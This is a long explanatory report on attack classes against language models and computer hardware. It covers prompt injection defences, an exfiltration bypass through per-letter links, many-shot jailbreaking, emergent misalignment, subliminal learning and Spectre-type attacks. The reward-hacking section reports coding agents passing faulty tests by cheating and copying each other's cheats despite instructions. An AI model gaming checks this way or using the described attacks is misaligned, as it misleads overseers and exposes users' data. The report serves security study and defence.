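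Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model checks each action before it happens. The company hired Trajectory Labs to test it with 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans. In a separate test, people approving actions by hand refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous ones, while auto mode would have blocked 89%.

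Later that month, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. He got the agent to unpack an archive and run a harmless-looking program that imports a standard Python module, but Python loaded a malicious file from the archive instead. In a few runs, Claude detected the intrusion and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison accepts a reader's objection that this isn't really prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker. Even a perfect score on injection tests would therefore not have ruled out this attack.

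### Restricting what an agent can do

Other designs assume that some injections will succeed. An agent is vulnerable to data theft when it can read private data, is exposed to untrusted text, and can send information out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode that restricts outgoing network requests using fixed rules rather than a model's judgement.

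Fixed rules can have gaps too. The Claude chatbot could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. This stopped an attacker from telling it to add private data to an address and open it. But Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. The site's record of visits revealed the name, and he obtained the user's home city and employer as well. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting Claude follow links from pages it had opened.

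A more general method puts a policy between the agent and its tools. The policy might let the agent read email but not forward it, whatever the model outputs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such system, Progent, which cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed by hand to get around Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because one handmade attack is a much weaker test than an extended search. The other designs of this type had been tested only against fixed sets of attacks. Twelve earlier defences that worked inside the model had also done well against fixed sets, but attacks designed for them later succeeded more than 90% of the time.

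David C credits Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major publications on this approach, in 2025. Their system, CaMeL, comes closest to a parameterised query. It turns the user's request into a fixed series of steps before reading any untrusted text. Text that arrives later can supply a value for a step, such as an email address, but can't add a step. A malicious document could still supply the wrong address, so CaMeL also needs rules about where each piece of data may go.

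Such designs suit tasks whose steps are known in advance. They are less useful when the agent has to read something to find out what to do next, as when a user asks it to deal with whatever is in their inbox. They also can't guarantee that the answer is right. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Even if the model has no tools and can't send anything out, it may recommend the wrong person.

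## Which failure classes were found in language models after their safety training?

Companies that release chatbots train them to refuse harmful requests. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two stages of this training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's weights until it imitates a set of good answers. The second stage, often reinforcement learning, pushes the model towards answers that people prefer. The developer then sends the finished model harmful requests and counts how many it refuses.

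A high refusal rate, like a classifier's accuracy, applies only to inputs that resemble those in the test. Researchers have found several kinds of failure in safety-trained models. Many-shot jailbreaking and prompt injection require an attacker, but other failures can occur without one.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next English word. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) note in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that in-context learning also improves summarising, arithmetic and reasoning, and that researchers still don't fully understand how it works.

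Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability against the model's safety training. The attacker writes a long prompt full of invented exchanges, called shots, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real question at the end.

A team at Anthropic found the attack by deliberate search. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues explain that they wanted a "fruit-fly" of long-prompt vulnerabilities, a case simple enough to study closely. They had a model without safety training write hundreds of example exchanges. Against Claude 2.0, the attack failed completely with five examples and worked consistently with 256. On yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B give the undesirable answers.

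The effect grows predictably. If *P* is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer after *n* examples, then on average

−log *P* = *C* × *n*⁻ᵅ + *K*

*C* measures the model's resistance at the start, α measures how fast it learns from the examples, and *K* is the limit that the right-hand side approaches as the prompt gets longer. With the invented values *C* = 8, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0, the right-hand side is 4 after 4 examples, so *P* is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. *P* rises to 37% after 64 examples and 61% after 256.

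Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised *C* but didn't reduce α. Training the model specifically to resist the attack, using prompts with up to ten examples, had the same result. If this training doubled *C* to 16 in the example above, the model would need 256 examples instead of 64 to reach 37%. This protection may be enough for a model that accepts only short prompts, but the team also found that combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower *C* again.

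In-context learning on harmless tasks follows the same kind of curve as the attack, which suggests that the two share a mechanism. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 learned faster from examples, and the attack worked better on them. Suppressing in-context learning to stop the attack would remove much of what makes the model useful.

### Why short tests missed it

According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), models could process about 4,000 tokens at once at the start of 2023, roughly a long essay, and some could process a million about a year later. Anil and colleagues used prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. If the longest held 256 exchanges, a 4,000-token prompt would have had room for only about 15.

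Other researchers had already tried the attack with a few examples, and safety training generally stopped that version. A tester who counted refusals on short prompts would therefore have correctly concluded that the model resisted them. The only hint of the weakness would have been a rise in *P*, which can increase steadily while still too small to produce a single harmful answer in a normal test.

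### Attempts to stop it

Anthropic told other developers about the attack before publishing it. It published partly because somebody else would probably discover the attack soon. The company had more success changing the prompt than retraining the model. Adding warnings before and after the user's text cut the success rate of one 205-example attack from 61% to 2%. Putting examples of refusals before the text cut it only to 54%.

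In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead put one example of a refusal after the final question. They report that this substantially reduces the success of several attacks that depend on long prompts or conversations. They argue that the attacker's examples act like a temporary round of fine-tuning. As they increased the number of these examples from 1 to 16 in two small models, the internal representation of a harmful question moved step by step from the region where the model represents harmful requests to the region for harmless ones. Their mathematical argument is an approximation that holds only for small changes, so it supports the fine-tuning explanation but doesn't prove it.

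Ackerman and Panickssery disagree with Anil and colleagues about retraining. They reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and then fine-tuned it on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks followed by proper refusals. This greatly flattened the curve and, on some datasets, removed the upward trend. The model also became less likely to refuse harmless requests. However, they trained on attacks with up to 65 examples and tested on attacks with up to 48, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 and tested on up to 30. The newer result shows that training can protect a model at the prompt lengths it was trained on, but it is weaker evidence about much longer prompts.

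In-context learning may not fully explain many-shot attacks. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that very long prompts can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when they contain harmless exchanges or meaningless filler. If so, filtering out harmful examples would solve only part of the problem.

Newer models can reason before they answer, which helps against many attacks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave two of OpenAI's o1 models more time to reason, and the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. Single-message tests can still understate a model's vulnerability. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4, while attacks that continued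 over several messages succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time, respectively.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to do one narrow thing badly could make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Training on comparable control data did not have this effect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team discovered the effect by accident.

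Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

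The fine-tuning seems to do more than wear away the safety training. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests did not show this general malice before the fine-tuning, but became misaligned to a similar degree after it.

The OpenAI group instead points to a pattern of activity inside the model that it calls a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it improved the misaligned versions. Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the model's internal representations from before the fine-tuning to compare 822 questions with the training data. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only instructed to act evil did not show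 this relationship. Putting the same training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The two findings are compatible if the toxic pattern can control the behaviour but the training data determines where it appears.

Rao and colleagues' misaligned models gave harmful answers to innocent questions but treated harmful questions much as before. A standard jailbreaking benchmark showed no strong sign of the misalignment, so a developer who repeated the usual refusal tests after fine-tuning could easily miss it.

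The effect also has limits. When the OpenAI group used data written by people rather than by a model, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 examples of safe financial advice repaired a model and seemed to protect it against further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the team matched the lengths, bad training could misalign the repaired model again.

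Measurements also differ between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, cut-off score and questions used, and that a low rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" on them. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but never saw the instruction about owls. Afterwards it was more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

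Some of the traits were more harmful. *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, Hughes's news report on the study's publication in *Nature* in 2026, describes models picking up violent tendencies from training data that never mentioned violence. Developers often train one model on another's output, and reading that output may not reveal the traits it passes on.

The discovery grew out of the work on emergent misalignment, and Owain Evans co-wrote both papers, so it looks more like the result of a deliberate search than a chance observation.

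One proposed explanation is that a model's weights link unrelated tokens. Making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely, so a student that learns to produce those numbers also becomes more likely to produce "owl". This would help explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, although researchers have found some weak transfer between different base models.

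Replications have been mixed. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found none in Llama 3.1. It also found that transfer depended on the wording around the task. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with the standing instructions used in its training, but only 12.9% without them. The rate before training was 8.9%.

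Nief and colleagues attribute the transfer to the training method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank sets how many independent directions the change can take. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, argue that this conclusion came from poorly chosen learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose. A student trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats named the cat 87% of the time at rank 1, but only 3% when all its weights were trained. Training all the weights needed orders of magnitude more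 data than rank 2 did. Transfer also grew stronger with more number lists and with a penalty on large changes to the weights, so the seemingly sensible precaution of keeping a model close to its original weights can strengthen transfer. These results are good evidence that the effect is not merely an artefact of LoRA.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A coding agent can sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents pick it up from one another. The experiments involved 20,111 agents and six leading models, but most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

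Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. When that record showed only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in it.

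In teams that started without any example to copy, 33% of agents still cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone with that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not get the sentence.

Even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well before the system had accepted a cheat, but once it had accepted one, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

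Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not.

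Vaid notes that Paglieri and colleagues had already seen cheating spread between agents earlier in 2026, in a swarm of AI research agents. Some of those agents reported a cheat to the others but had no means of stopping its spread. Research in social psychology shows that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. Vaid expected agents to behave similarly and recorded predictions before each experiment. The results matched the predictions only partly. Agents copied accepted cheats more than rejected ones, but most copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected. Vaid suggests that agents also learn a method that works from the record, which matters a great deal when every honest solution fails.

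The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed sharply, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

That doesn't show that all Claude models are immune. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they learned to cheat, then gave the code those models wrote to other agents as reference material. Claude Opus 4.7 adopted one kind of cheat in 51.5% of its submissions after seeing three examples and 84.9% after seeing ten, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. Having an agent review the code before delivery reduced the number of cheats, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

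## What makes a failure class new, and not another instance of an old one?

Under the working definition, an attack class is new if the existing tests would have missed it even when run perfectly. Many-shot jailbreaking is an awkward case. It is not new by this definition, because researchers had already tried the attack with a few examples, and a perfect version of their test would have kept adding examples until the prompt was full and found it. But safety training that stopped the attack with a few examples failed when there were many, which is a reason to call it new.

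Security researchers have no agreed criteria for novelty. The four tests below are this reference's own, and each "yes" counts towards calling a class new:

1. Would a perfect tool for the known classes have missed it?
2. Does it break an assumption that no written threat model stated?
3. Do existing fixes fail to carry over?
4. Did its discovery lead quickly to many further instances?

The format string attacks of 2000 meet all four criteria for a new class. A flawless search for buffer overflows would have missed them, programmers had tacitly assumed that user input could not control `printf`, StackGuard didn't stop them, and people soon found dozens more. The wu-ftpd buffer overflow published in 1999 belonged to a known class and meets none of the criteria.

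The perfect tool needs a limit. If the known class is "outsiders make a program misbehave", a perfect tool for it would report everything, and nothing could ever be new. The fair comparison is with classes as people had described them before the discovery. Even then, the answers for some cases are mixed:

| Case | Perfect tool misses it? | Unstated assumption? | Old fixes fail? | Many further instances? |
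|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre | Yes | Mostly yes | Yes | Yes |
| ColumnDisturb | Yes, if it looks only for Rowhammer | Mostly no | Yes, but their principles survive | Not yet |
| Prompt injection | Yes, if it looks only for SQL injection | Only for the indirect form | Yes | Yes |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | No | Yes | Partly | Some |

### Four contested cases

Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, argues that Spectre was a new combination of existing techniques. She traces side channels back to the 1950s. In 1956, British intelligence bugged a telephone next to the cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London and worked out the machine's daily settings from its clicks. In the mid-2000s, Colin Percival extracted whole keys using cache timing and explored the risks of combining caches with speculative execution.

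Randal classifies Spectre as primarily a fault attack. The attacker causes a false prediction in the processor, much as earlier attackers caused faults by disturbing a chip's voltage, and then uses a side channel to collect what the fault exposes. She calls this "a small step of evolution" and also a new class. There is good reason to treat the combination as its own class, because the old tools would have missed it even if somebody had run them all. A search for wrong results would have found none, and constant-time code would have passed a check for timing leaks that covered only the steps a program is supposed to take.

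Most people had tacitly assumed that work the processor discards leaves nothing useful behind. seL4's developers were a partial exception, because they had stated in writing that their proof did not cover timing. Randal describes hundreds of papers in six years and a "combinatorial explosion" of variants, since an attacker could potentially use any predictor to introduce the fault and any hidden processor state to leak the secret.

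ColumnDisturb, which flips bits through the wires that connect a column of memory cells, is harder to classify. Yüksel and colleagues call it "fundamentally different" from Rowhammer. A perfect Rowhammer test would check the few rows around the one being hammered and miss the thousands of others at risk. A retention test, which leaves memory without refreshes to find leaky cells, would also miss many affected cells. When the team stopped refreshes for 512 milliseconds, ColumnDisturb flipped more bits than leakage alone in every manufacturer's modules, on average about 1.6 times as many for SK Hynix, 62 times for Micron and 153 times for Samsung.

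A tester who had described the known class more broadly, as "reading memory can change other memory", would have checked every row and found the problem. Rowhammer had already disproved the assumption that reading one address leaves the rest of memory unchanged. ColumnDisturb disproved only the narrower assumption that the damage stays nearby. Researchers had stated that assumption openly and called the reach of the damage its "blast radius".

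Existing Rowhammer defences work row by row, so they don't carry over directly. Kakolyris and colleagues considered adapting PRAC, the per-row counters planned for future memory, but each alarm from a counter would require refreshing about 3,000 rows. But the principles behind the old defences still work. One of the team's two designs refreshes rows at random after activations, as PARA did for Rowhammer, but chooses them from three whole blocks instead of the immediate neighbours. In simulations of more fragile future chips, this design slowed programs by 2.7% on average.

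ColumnDisturb has not yet led to a practical attack, let alone a family of them. This is weak evidence against calling it a class, because ColumnDisturb became public only in October 2025 and studying it takes specialised equipment. The number of further instances found always depends partly on how many people are looking for them.

Whether the perfect tool would detect prompt injection depends on what it checks for. A flawless SQL injection scanner checks whether a visitor's text can change a database command, so it would find nothing wrong with a translation service that has no database. A tool for injection in general would check whether outsiders' text can reach anything that follows commands, so it would flag every application in which a language model reads a stranger's text. Those reports would be correct, but unlike reports of SQL injection, they would not lead the programmer to a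 line of code to fix.

The original form of prompt injection broke no unstated assumption, because web developers already knew that outsiders' text might contain commands. The indirect form broke developers' unstated assumption that the attacker would be the user. Further instances appeared within days of the first public examples. Prompt injection still tops the 2026 list of risks for language model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

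Many-shot jailbreaking is the least convincing example of a new class. Its discovery exposed the tacit assumption that a model which resists a few harmful examples in its prompt will also resist hundreds, and ordinary safety training only increased the number of examples the attack needed. But later training greatly reduced the attack's effect, at least at the prompt lengths used in that training. Many-shot jailbreaking is best described as a known attack that became effective when developers let models accept long prompts.

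Attack classes often exploit a feature that is working as intended. Return-oriented programming relies on ordinary return instructions, and Spectre relies on ordinary branch prediction. An attack that relies on ordinary learning from examples could therefore still be a new class.

### Looking for attacks on the empty branches

Classifying known attacks can reveal unknown ones. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, November 2018) arranged Spectre, Meltdown and related attacks in a tree. Transient execution is the paper's term for work that a processor starts and later discards. The tree first divides attacks by what causes the discarded work. In Spectre-type attacks the cause is a wrong prediction, and in Meltdown-type attacks it is a fault, such as an attempt to read forbidden memory.

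The Spectre side then divides by which of the processor's four predictors the attacker exploits. Three of these divide again by how the attacker trains the predictor. The training can happen inside the victim's program or in a separate one, and it can use the branch under attack or a different branch that the predictor does not distinguish from it. This gives four combinations for each of those three predictors, and nobody had described an attack for some of them. The Meltdown side divides by type of fault, and researchers had tried only some of those too.

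The team then tested the gaps. The first version of the paper reports seven new attacks: five ways to train a predictor and two Meltdown variants. A later version counts six, with four ways to train a predictor. One of the Meltdown variants gets past memory protection keys, an Intel feature that lets a program lock parts of its own memory. The other gets past an x86 instruction that checks array bounds, and it works on AMD processors, which many people had thought immune to attacks of this type. Six other fault types that the team was the first to explore gave negative results, so the tree helped the researchers choose what to test but didn't let them predict which attacks would work.

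The new attacks were probably not new classes. Canella and colleagues write that the training methods "are not new variants of Spectre". A perfect detector for Spectre, as its discoverers defined it, would have caught them all, because that definition covers any way of inducing the victim to run the wrong instructions speculatively. The two Meltdown variants likewise fit the existing description of a processor that uses forbidden data after a fault. The evidence from fixes is more mixed, because some attacks still worked on machines with patches meant to stop them, but a processor can block Meltdown-type leaks in general by replacing the forbidden data with a dummy value.

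The fixes are also a reason to treat Spectre and Meltdown as two classes, although Randal puts them in one. Canella and colleagues argue that the two attacks exploit different properties of the processor and need separate defences. The dummy value that stops Meltdown doesn't stop Spectre, because in Spectre the victim's program is allowed to read the data.

*Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (Xiong, 2020) similarly used a classification to suggest potential new attacks and judge how feasible they were. According to MITRE's *CWE-1420*, an entry in the standard catalogue of computer flaws, another group found new weaknesses by systematically examining the events that make a processor throw away its current work.

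A classification tree can only include combinations of the features its makers chose. It is a good way to find missing members of a known class, but finding a new class usually requires asking a new question. A tree of cache attacks drawn in 2015 might have had a branch for every kind of cache and every way to time it, but it would have had no place for Spectre unless someone had asked whether the victim's instructions were ever supposed to run.

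### How the standard catalogue treats novelty

The catalogue is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), run by the US nonprofit MITRE. Its latest version came out on 28 October 2026 and contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* divides them into four levels of detail, called pillar, class, base and variant. A pillar describes only one or two aspects of a flaw, such as the behaviour that goes wrong, while a variant describes three or more and applies to a particular language, technology or resource. A CWE "class" is therefore much broader than an attack class. The entries for transient execution and prompt injection are both at the base level.

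Whether a flaw is new depends on the level of classification. In the CWE hierarchy, Spectre falls under the broad class "Incorrect Resource Transfer Between Spheres", along with other flaws in which something crosses a boundary it shouldn't. At the more specific base level, it needed its own entry, CWE-1420, which is the main one for transient execution.

How long the catalogue took to add Spectre also depends on how the attack is described. MITRE's *CWE-1037* appeared on 29 March 2018, 85 days after the attacks became public, and lists both Spectre and Meltdown as examples. It describes a processor whose optimisations remove or change a protection the programmer wrote. That fits the bounds check that Spectre bypasses, but the entry omits how the secret leaks.

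MITRE then added *CWE-1342* in October 2021. It covers sensitive traces that remain in the processor after transient execution, and places Spectre under yet another entry, on biased predictors. An Intel researcher submitted CWE-1420, which covers the shared cause, in September 2023. MITRE published it only on 29 February 2024, more than six years after Spectre was disclosed. CWE-1037, CWE-1342 and CWE-1420 remain in the catalogue under three different parent entries.

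Prompt injection got its own entry in MITRE's CWE catalogue just over two years after Willison named it in September 2022, and about 30 months after Preamble privately reported it to OpenAI. A working group formed in June 2024 to find gaps in the catalogue's coverage of AI. In July, MITRE added prompt injection to an existing entry as an example of that weakness, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2024). In November, it listed prompt injection as a separate weakness, *CWE-1427*.

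Vendors patched Spectre and Meltdown without waiting for a catalogue entry. But companies also use the catalogue to record the causes of their flaws. Microsoft, for example, began publishing CWE labels for its own vulnerabilities in April 2024. Until a new kind of flaw has an entry, people have to file it under something else, which makes the pattern harder to see in the records.

Even when a failure class has its own entry, the records can be misleading. In August 2026, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed only 19 published vulnerabilities under prompt injection, surprisingly few for the class at the top of OWASP's list. This may be partly because MITRE warns users that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking might belong under other entries.

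The prompt injection entry also shows how a classification can suggest the wrong fix. MITRE files it under command injection and rates cleaning the input of "misleading or dangerous characters" as highly effective. But an attacker can hijack a model with ordinary English, and MITRE acknowledges in the same entry that a model often has no way to recognise malicious instructions. The program in MITRE's example can reject anything other than the two catalogue numbers it expects, but an assistant that reads email can't restrict its input that way.

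The October 2026 version of the catalogue can record more precisely how two related entries differ, for example in behaviour or technology. This is more useful than only ruling on whether a flaw is new. Prompt injection could be recorded as resembling command injection in how the attacker gets in but differing in what interprets the command.

### Why the answer matters

If a failure is an instance of a known class, more of the same testing is a sensible response. To test for many-shot jailbreaking, for example, a developer can run the existing jailbreak tests at every prompt length the model accepts. A new class requires a change to the threat model, because more testing under the old assumptions would keep missing it. After indirect prompt injection was discovered, developers had to add people who write web pages and emails to their list of possible attackers.

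Treating a class as a series of separate instances leads to narrow patches. Canella and colleagues found that many defences against transient execution attacks blocked one route for leaking the secret without dealing with the cause. MITRE gives the example of InvisiSpec, an early design that hid speculative reads from the data caches but left other routes open. Randal complains that far too many hardware engineers study only the first few Spectre variants. Mistaking an instance for a new class can also be expensive, since a changed threat model may require new hardware or a redesigned application.

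When the tests disagree about whether a failure class is new, defenders can base their response on the result of each test. ColumnDisturb requires memory makers to count activations differently, but software developers already had to allow for bits flipping in memory. Prompt injection in its original form required developers to give up on the old repair and limit what a hijacked model could do, though it gave them no new reason to distrust users' text.

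## How long do attack classes go unnoticed, and do attackers use them once they are found?

Spectre became public about 22 years after Intel began selling x86 processors with speculative execution, whereas many-shot jailbreaking became public about a year after developers let models accept long prompts. The table compares ten attack classes by four dates: when the enabling feature came into wide use, the earliest known warning, the first public demonstration, and the first confirmed use by real attackers.

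| Attack class | Feature in wide use | Earliest known warning | Public demonstration | First confirmed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler backdoor | Early 1970s | 1974 | 1984 | 2009 (Induc, a close relative) |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1977 (DES) | By 1974, in secret | 1990 | None known |
| Format strings | 1980s | About 1990 | June 2000 | June 2000 |
| Return-oriented programming | 1980s or earlier | 1997 | 2007 | About 2010 |
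| SQL injection | Late 1990s | December 1998 | December 1998 | 2000 |
| Rowhammer | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 (bit flips), 2015 (exploit) | None known |
| Spectre and Meltdown | 1995 | 1995 | January 2018 | None known |
| Adversarial images | 2012 | 2004 (spam filters) | December 2013 | Unknown |
| Prompt injection | 2020 (GPT-3) | May 2022, in private | September 2022 | September 2022 (pranks) |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 2023 | Before 2024 (with few examples) | 2024 | Unknown |

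Some of these dates are judgement calls. The first use listed for SQL injection is Forristal's own break-in at PacketStorm, but it is unclear when criminals first used the technique. "None known" means only that no public report confirms an attack.

Format strings are the only class in the table that defenders learned about from an attack. Researchers described each of the others before anyone used it to do harm, as far as is publicly known.

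### Why the lags can't be averaged

An average lag would leave out the attack classes that nobody has discovered yet, which may have the longest lags. Suppose developers introduce two risky features every year. One has a flaw that takes two years to discover, and the other has a flaw that takes 20, so the true average is 11 years. Somebody who looked in late 2026 at features introduced since 2016 would see only two-year lags, because nobody will discover the first of the slow flaws until 2036.

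Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They can record that each of these patients survived for at least a certain time, and use that to correct the average. We can't make the same correction for attack classes because nobody can list the undiscovered ones.

The choice of cases introduces a bias in the other direction, because people remember attacks that overturned years of confidence. An attack class that somebody noticed in a product's first month, before anyone relied on the product, would be unlikely to appear in a table like this one.

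Someone may discover an attack class in secret before it becomes public, so the date of its first public demonstration is only the latest possible date of discovery. IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis before DES became a standard, so the interval from 1977 to 1990 measures only how long the technique took to be published. Preamble found prompt injection at least four months before the public did. Intelligence agencies and criminals may have found other classes earlier still.

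The starting date also depends on hindsight. Return-oriented programming needs return addresses that an attacker can overwrite, which programs had in the 1980s. But attackers had no reason to reuse a program's existing code until defenders stopped injected code from running, which Solar Designer's patch did in 1997 and Windows did for a mass market in 2004. The lag before Shacham's 2007 paper is therefore more than 20, ten or three years, depending on which of these counts as the enabling feature.

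Spectre has the same difficulty. Speculative execution is dangerous mainly when untrusted programs run on a processor that also handles other people's secrets, as happens in web browsers and cloud data centres. Measuring the lag from the growth of cloud computing in the late 2000s would cut it by more than half.

Warnings are also easier to recognise in hindsight. The 1995 paper on Intel's processors described many possible weaknesses, and readers singled out its remarks on caches and prefetching only after Meltdown. The stray `%8f` that crashed a Unix shell around 1990 was, at the time, one odd bug among many. To judge fairly how well people heed warnings, we would also have to count the warnings that came to nothing, which nobody has done.

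### Are attack classes in AI discovered faster?

In the table, the two attack classes specific to language models took one or two years to become public. These times could be short simply because the models are new. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so an attack that depends on models of its kind can't yet have gone unnoticed for more than about six years. For attacks that depend on long prompts, the limit is about three years.

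A fairer comparison would count the classes discovered in each technology's first six years. By that measure, AI doesn't stand out. Researchers demonstrated Rowhammer within five years of the oldest vulnerable memory module, and SQL injection became public when few websites used full SQL databases. These may have been exceptions, but prompt injection and many-shot jailbreaking may be exceptions too.

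New attack classes may be easier to discover in language models. Goodside's demonstration of prompt injection needed only a sentence of English, while the team that defeated the "Rowhammer-free" chips had to study them with a custom memory controller. Earlier classes also inspire new ones, as SQL injection inspired prompt injection.

Having more researchers probably also shortens the time an attack class goes unnoticed, though the best evidence comes from hardware, where three groups independently found Meltdown after security researchers began studying processors. Anthropic found many-shot jailbreaking by deliberately searching for new kinds of weakness, which few software companies did in the 1990s.

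Other AI cases took longer. Researchers found KataGo's weakness about three years after its release. The lag for adversarial images is well over a decade if it is measured from the 1990s, when neural networks were already reading bank cheques, instead of from 2012. The short lags in the table are therefore weak evidence that AI's attack classes are being discovered quickly. We would expect short lags in a young technology even if most of its attack classes were still undiscovered.

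### Which classes became routine

Attackers widely adopted SQL injection and return-oriented programming. In 2025, 27 years after the Phrack article, SQL injection and command injection were common in companies' web-facing equipment and gave attackers a "rudimentary" way in, according to Google's review of that year's attacks, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

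By about 2010, attackers were using return-oriented chains in malicious PDF files. Counts of attacks rarely show how common the method is, because attacks are classified by the flaw that let the attacker in, not by what the attacker did next. But about 35% of the previously unknown flaws that Charrier and colleagues tracked in 2025 involved memory corruption, which can let an attacker overwrite a return address. On a system that blocks injected data from executing, attackers often exploit such a flaw by reusing code already in memory.

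Spectre and Rowhammer have no comparable record. According to Antipov, no real Rowhammer incidents had occurred as of October 2026. No public report confirms that criminals or spies have stolen data with Spectre or Meltdown either, although working demonstrations have existed for years.

The effort required probably explains much of the difference. An attacker can try SQL injection remotely on thousands of websites, and one success may yield a whole database. A Spectre attacker must first get a program running on the victim's machine and adapt it to that processor. The attack that Trujillo and Yan presented in August 2026 then reads about five bytes a second. Attackers who can already run a program on the machine often have easier ways to steal the same data, and a fraudulent email may work better for those who can't.

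### What the counts of exploited flaws record

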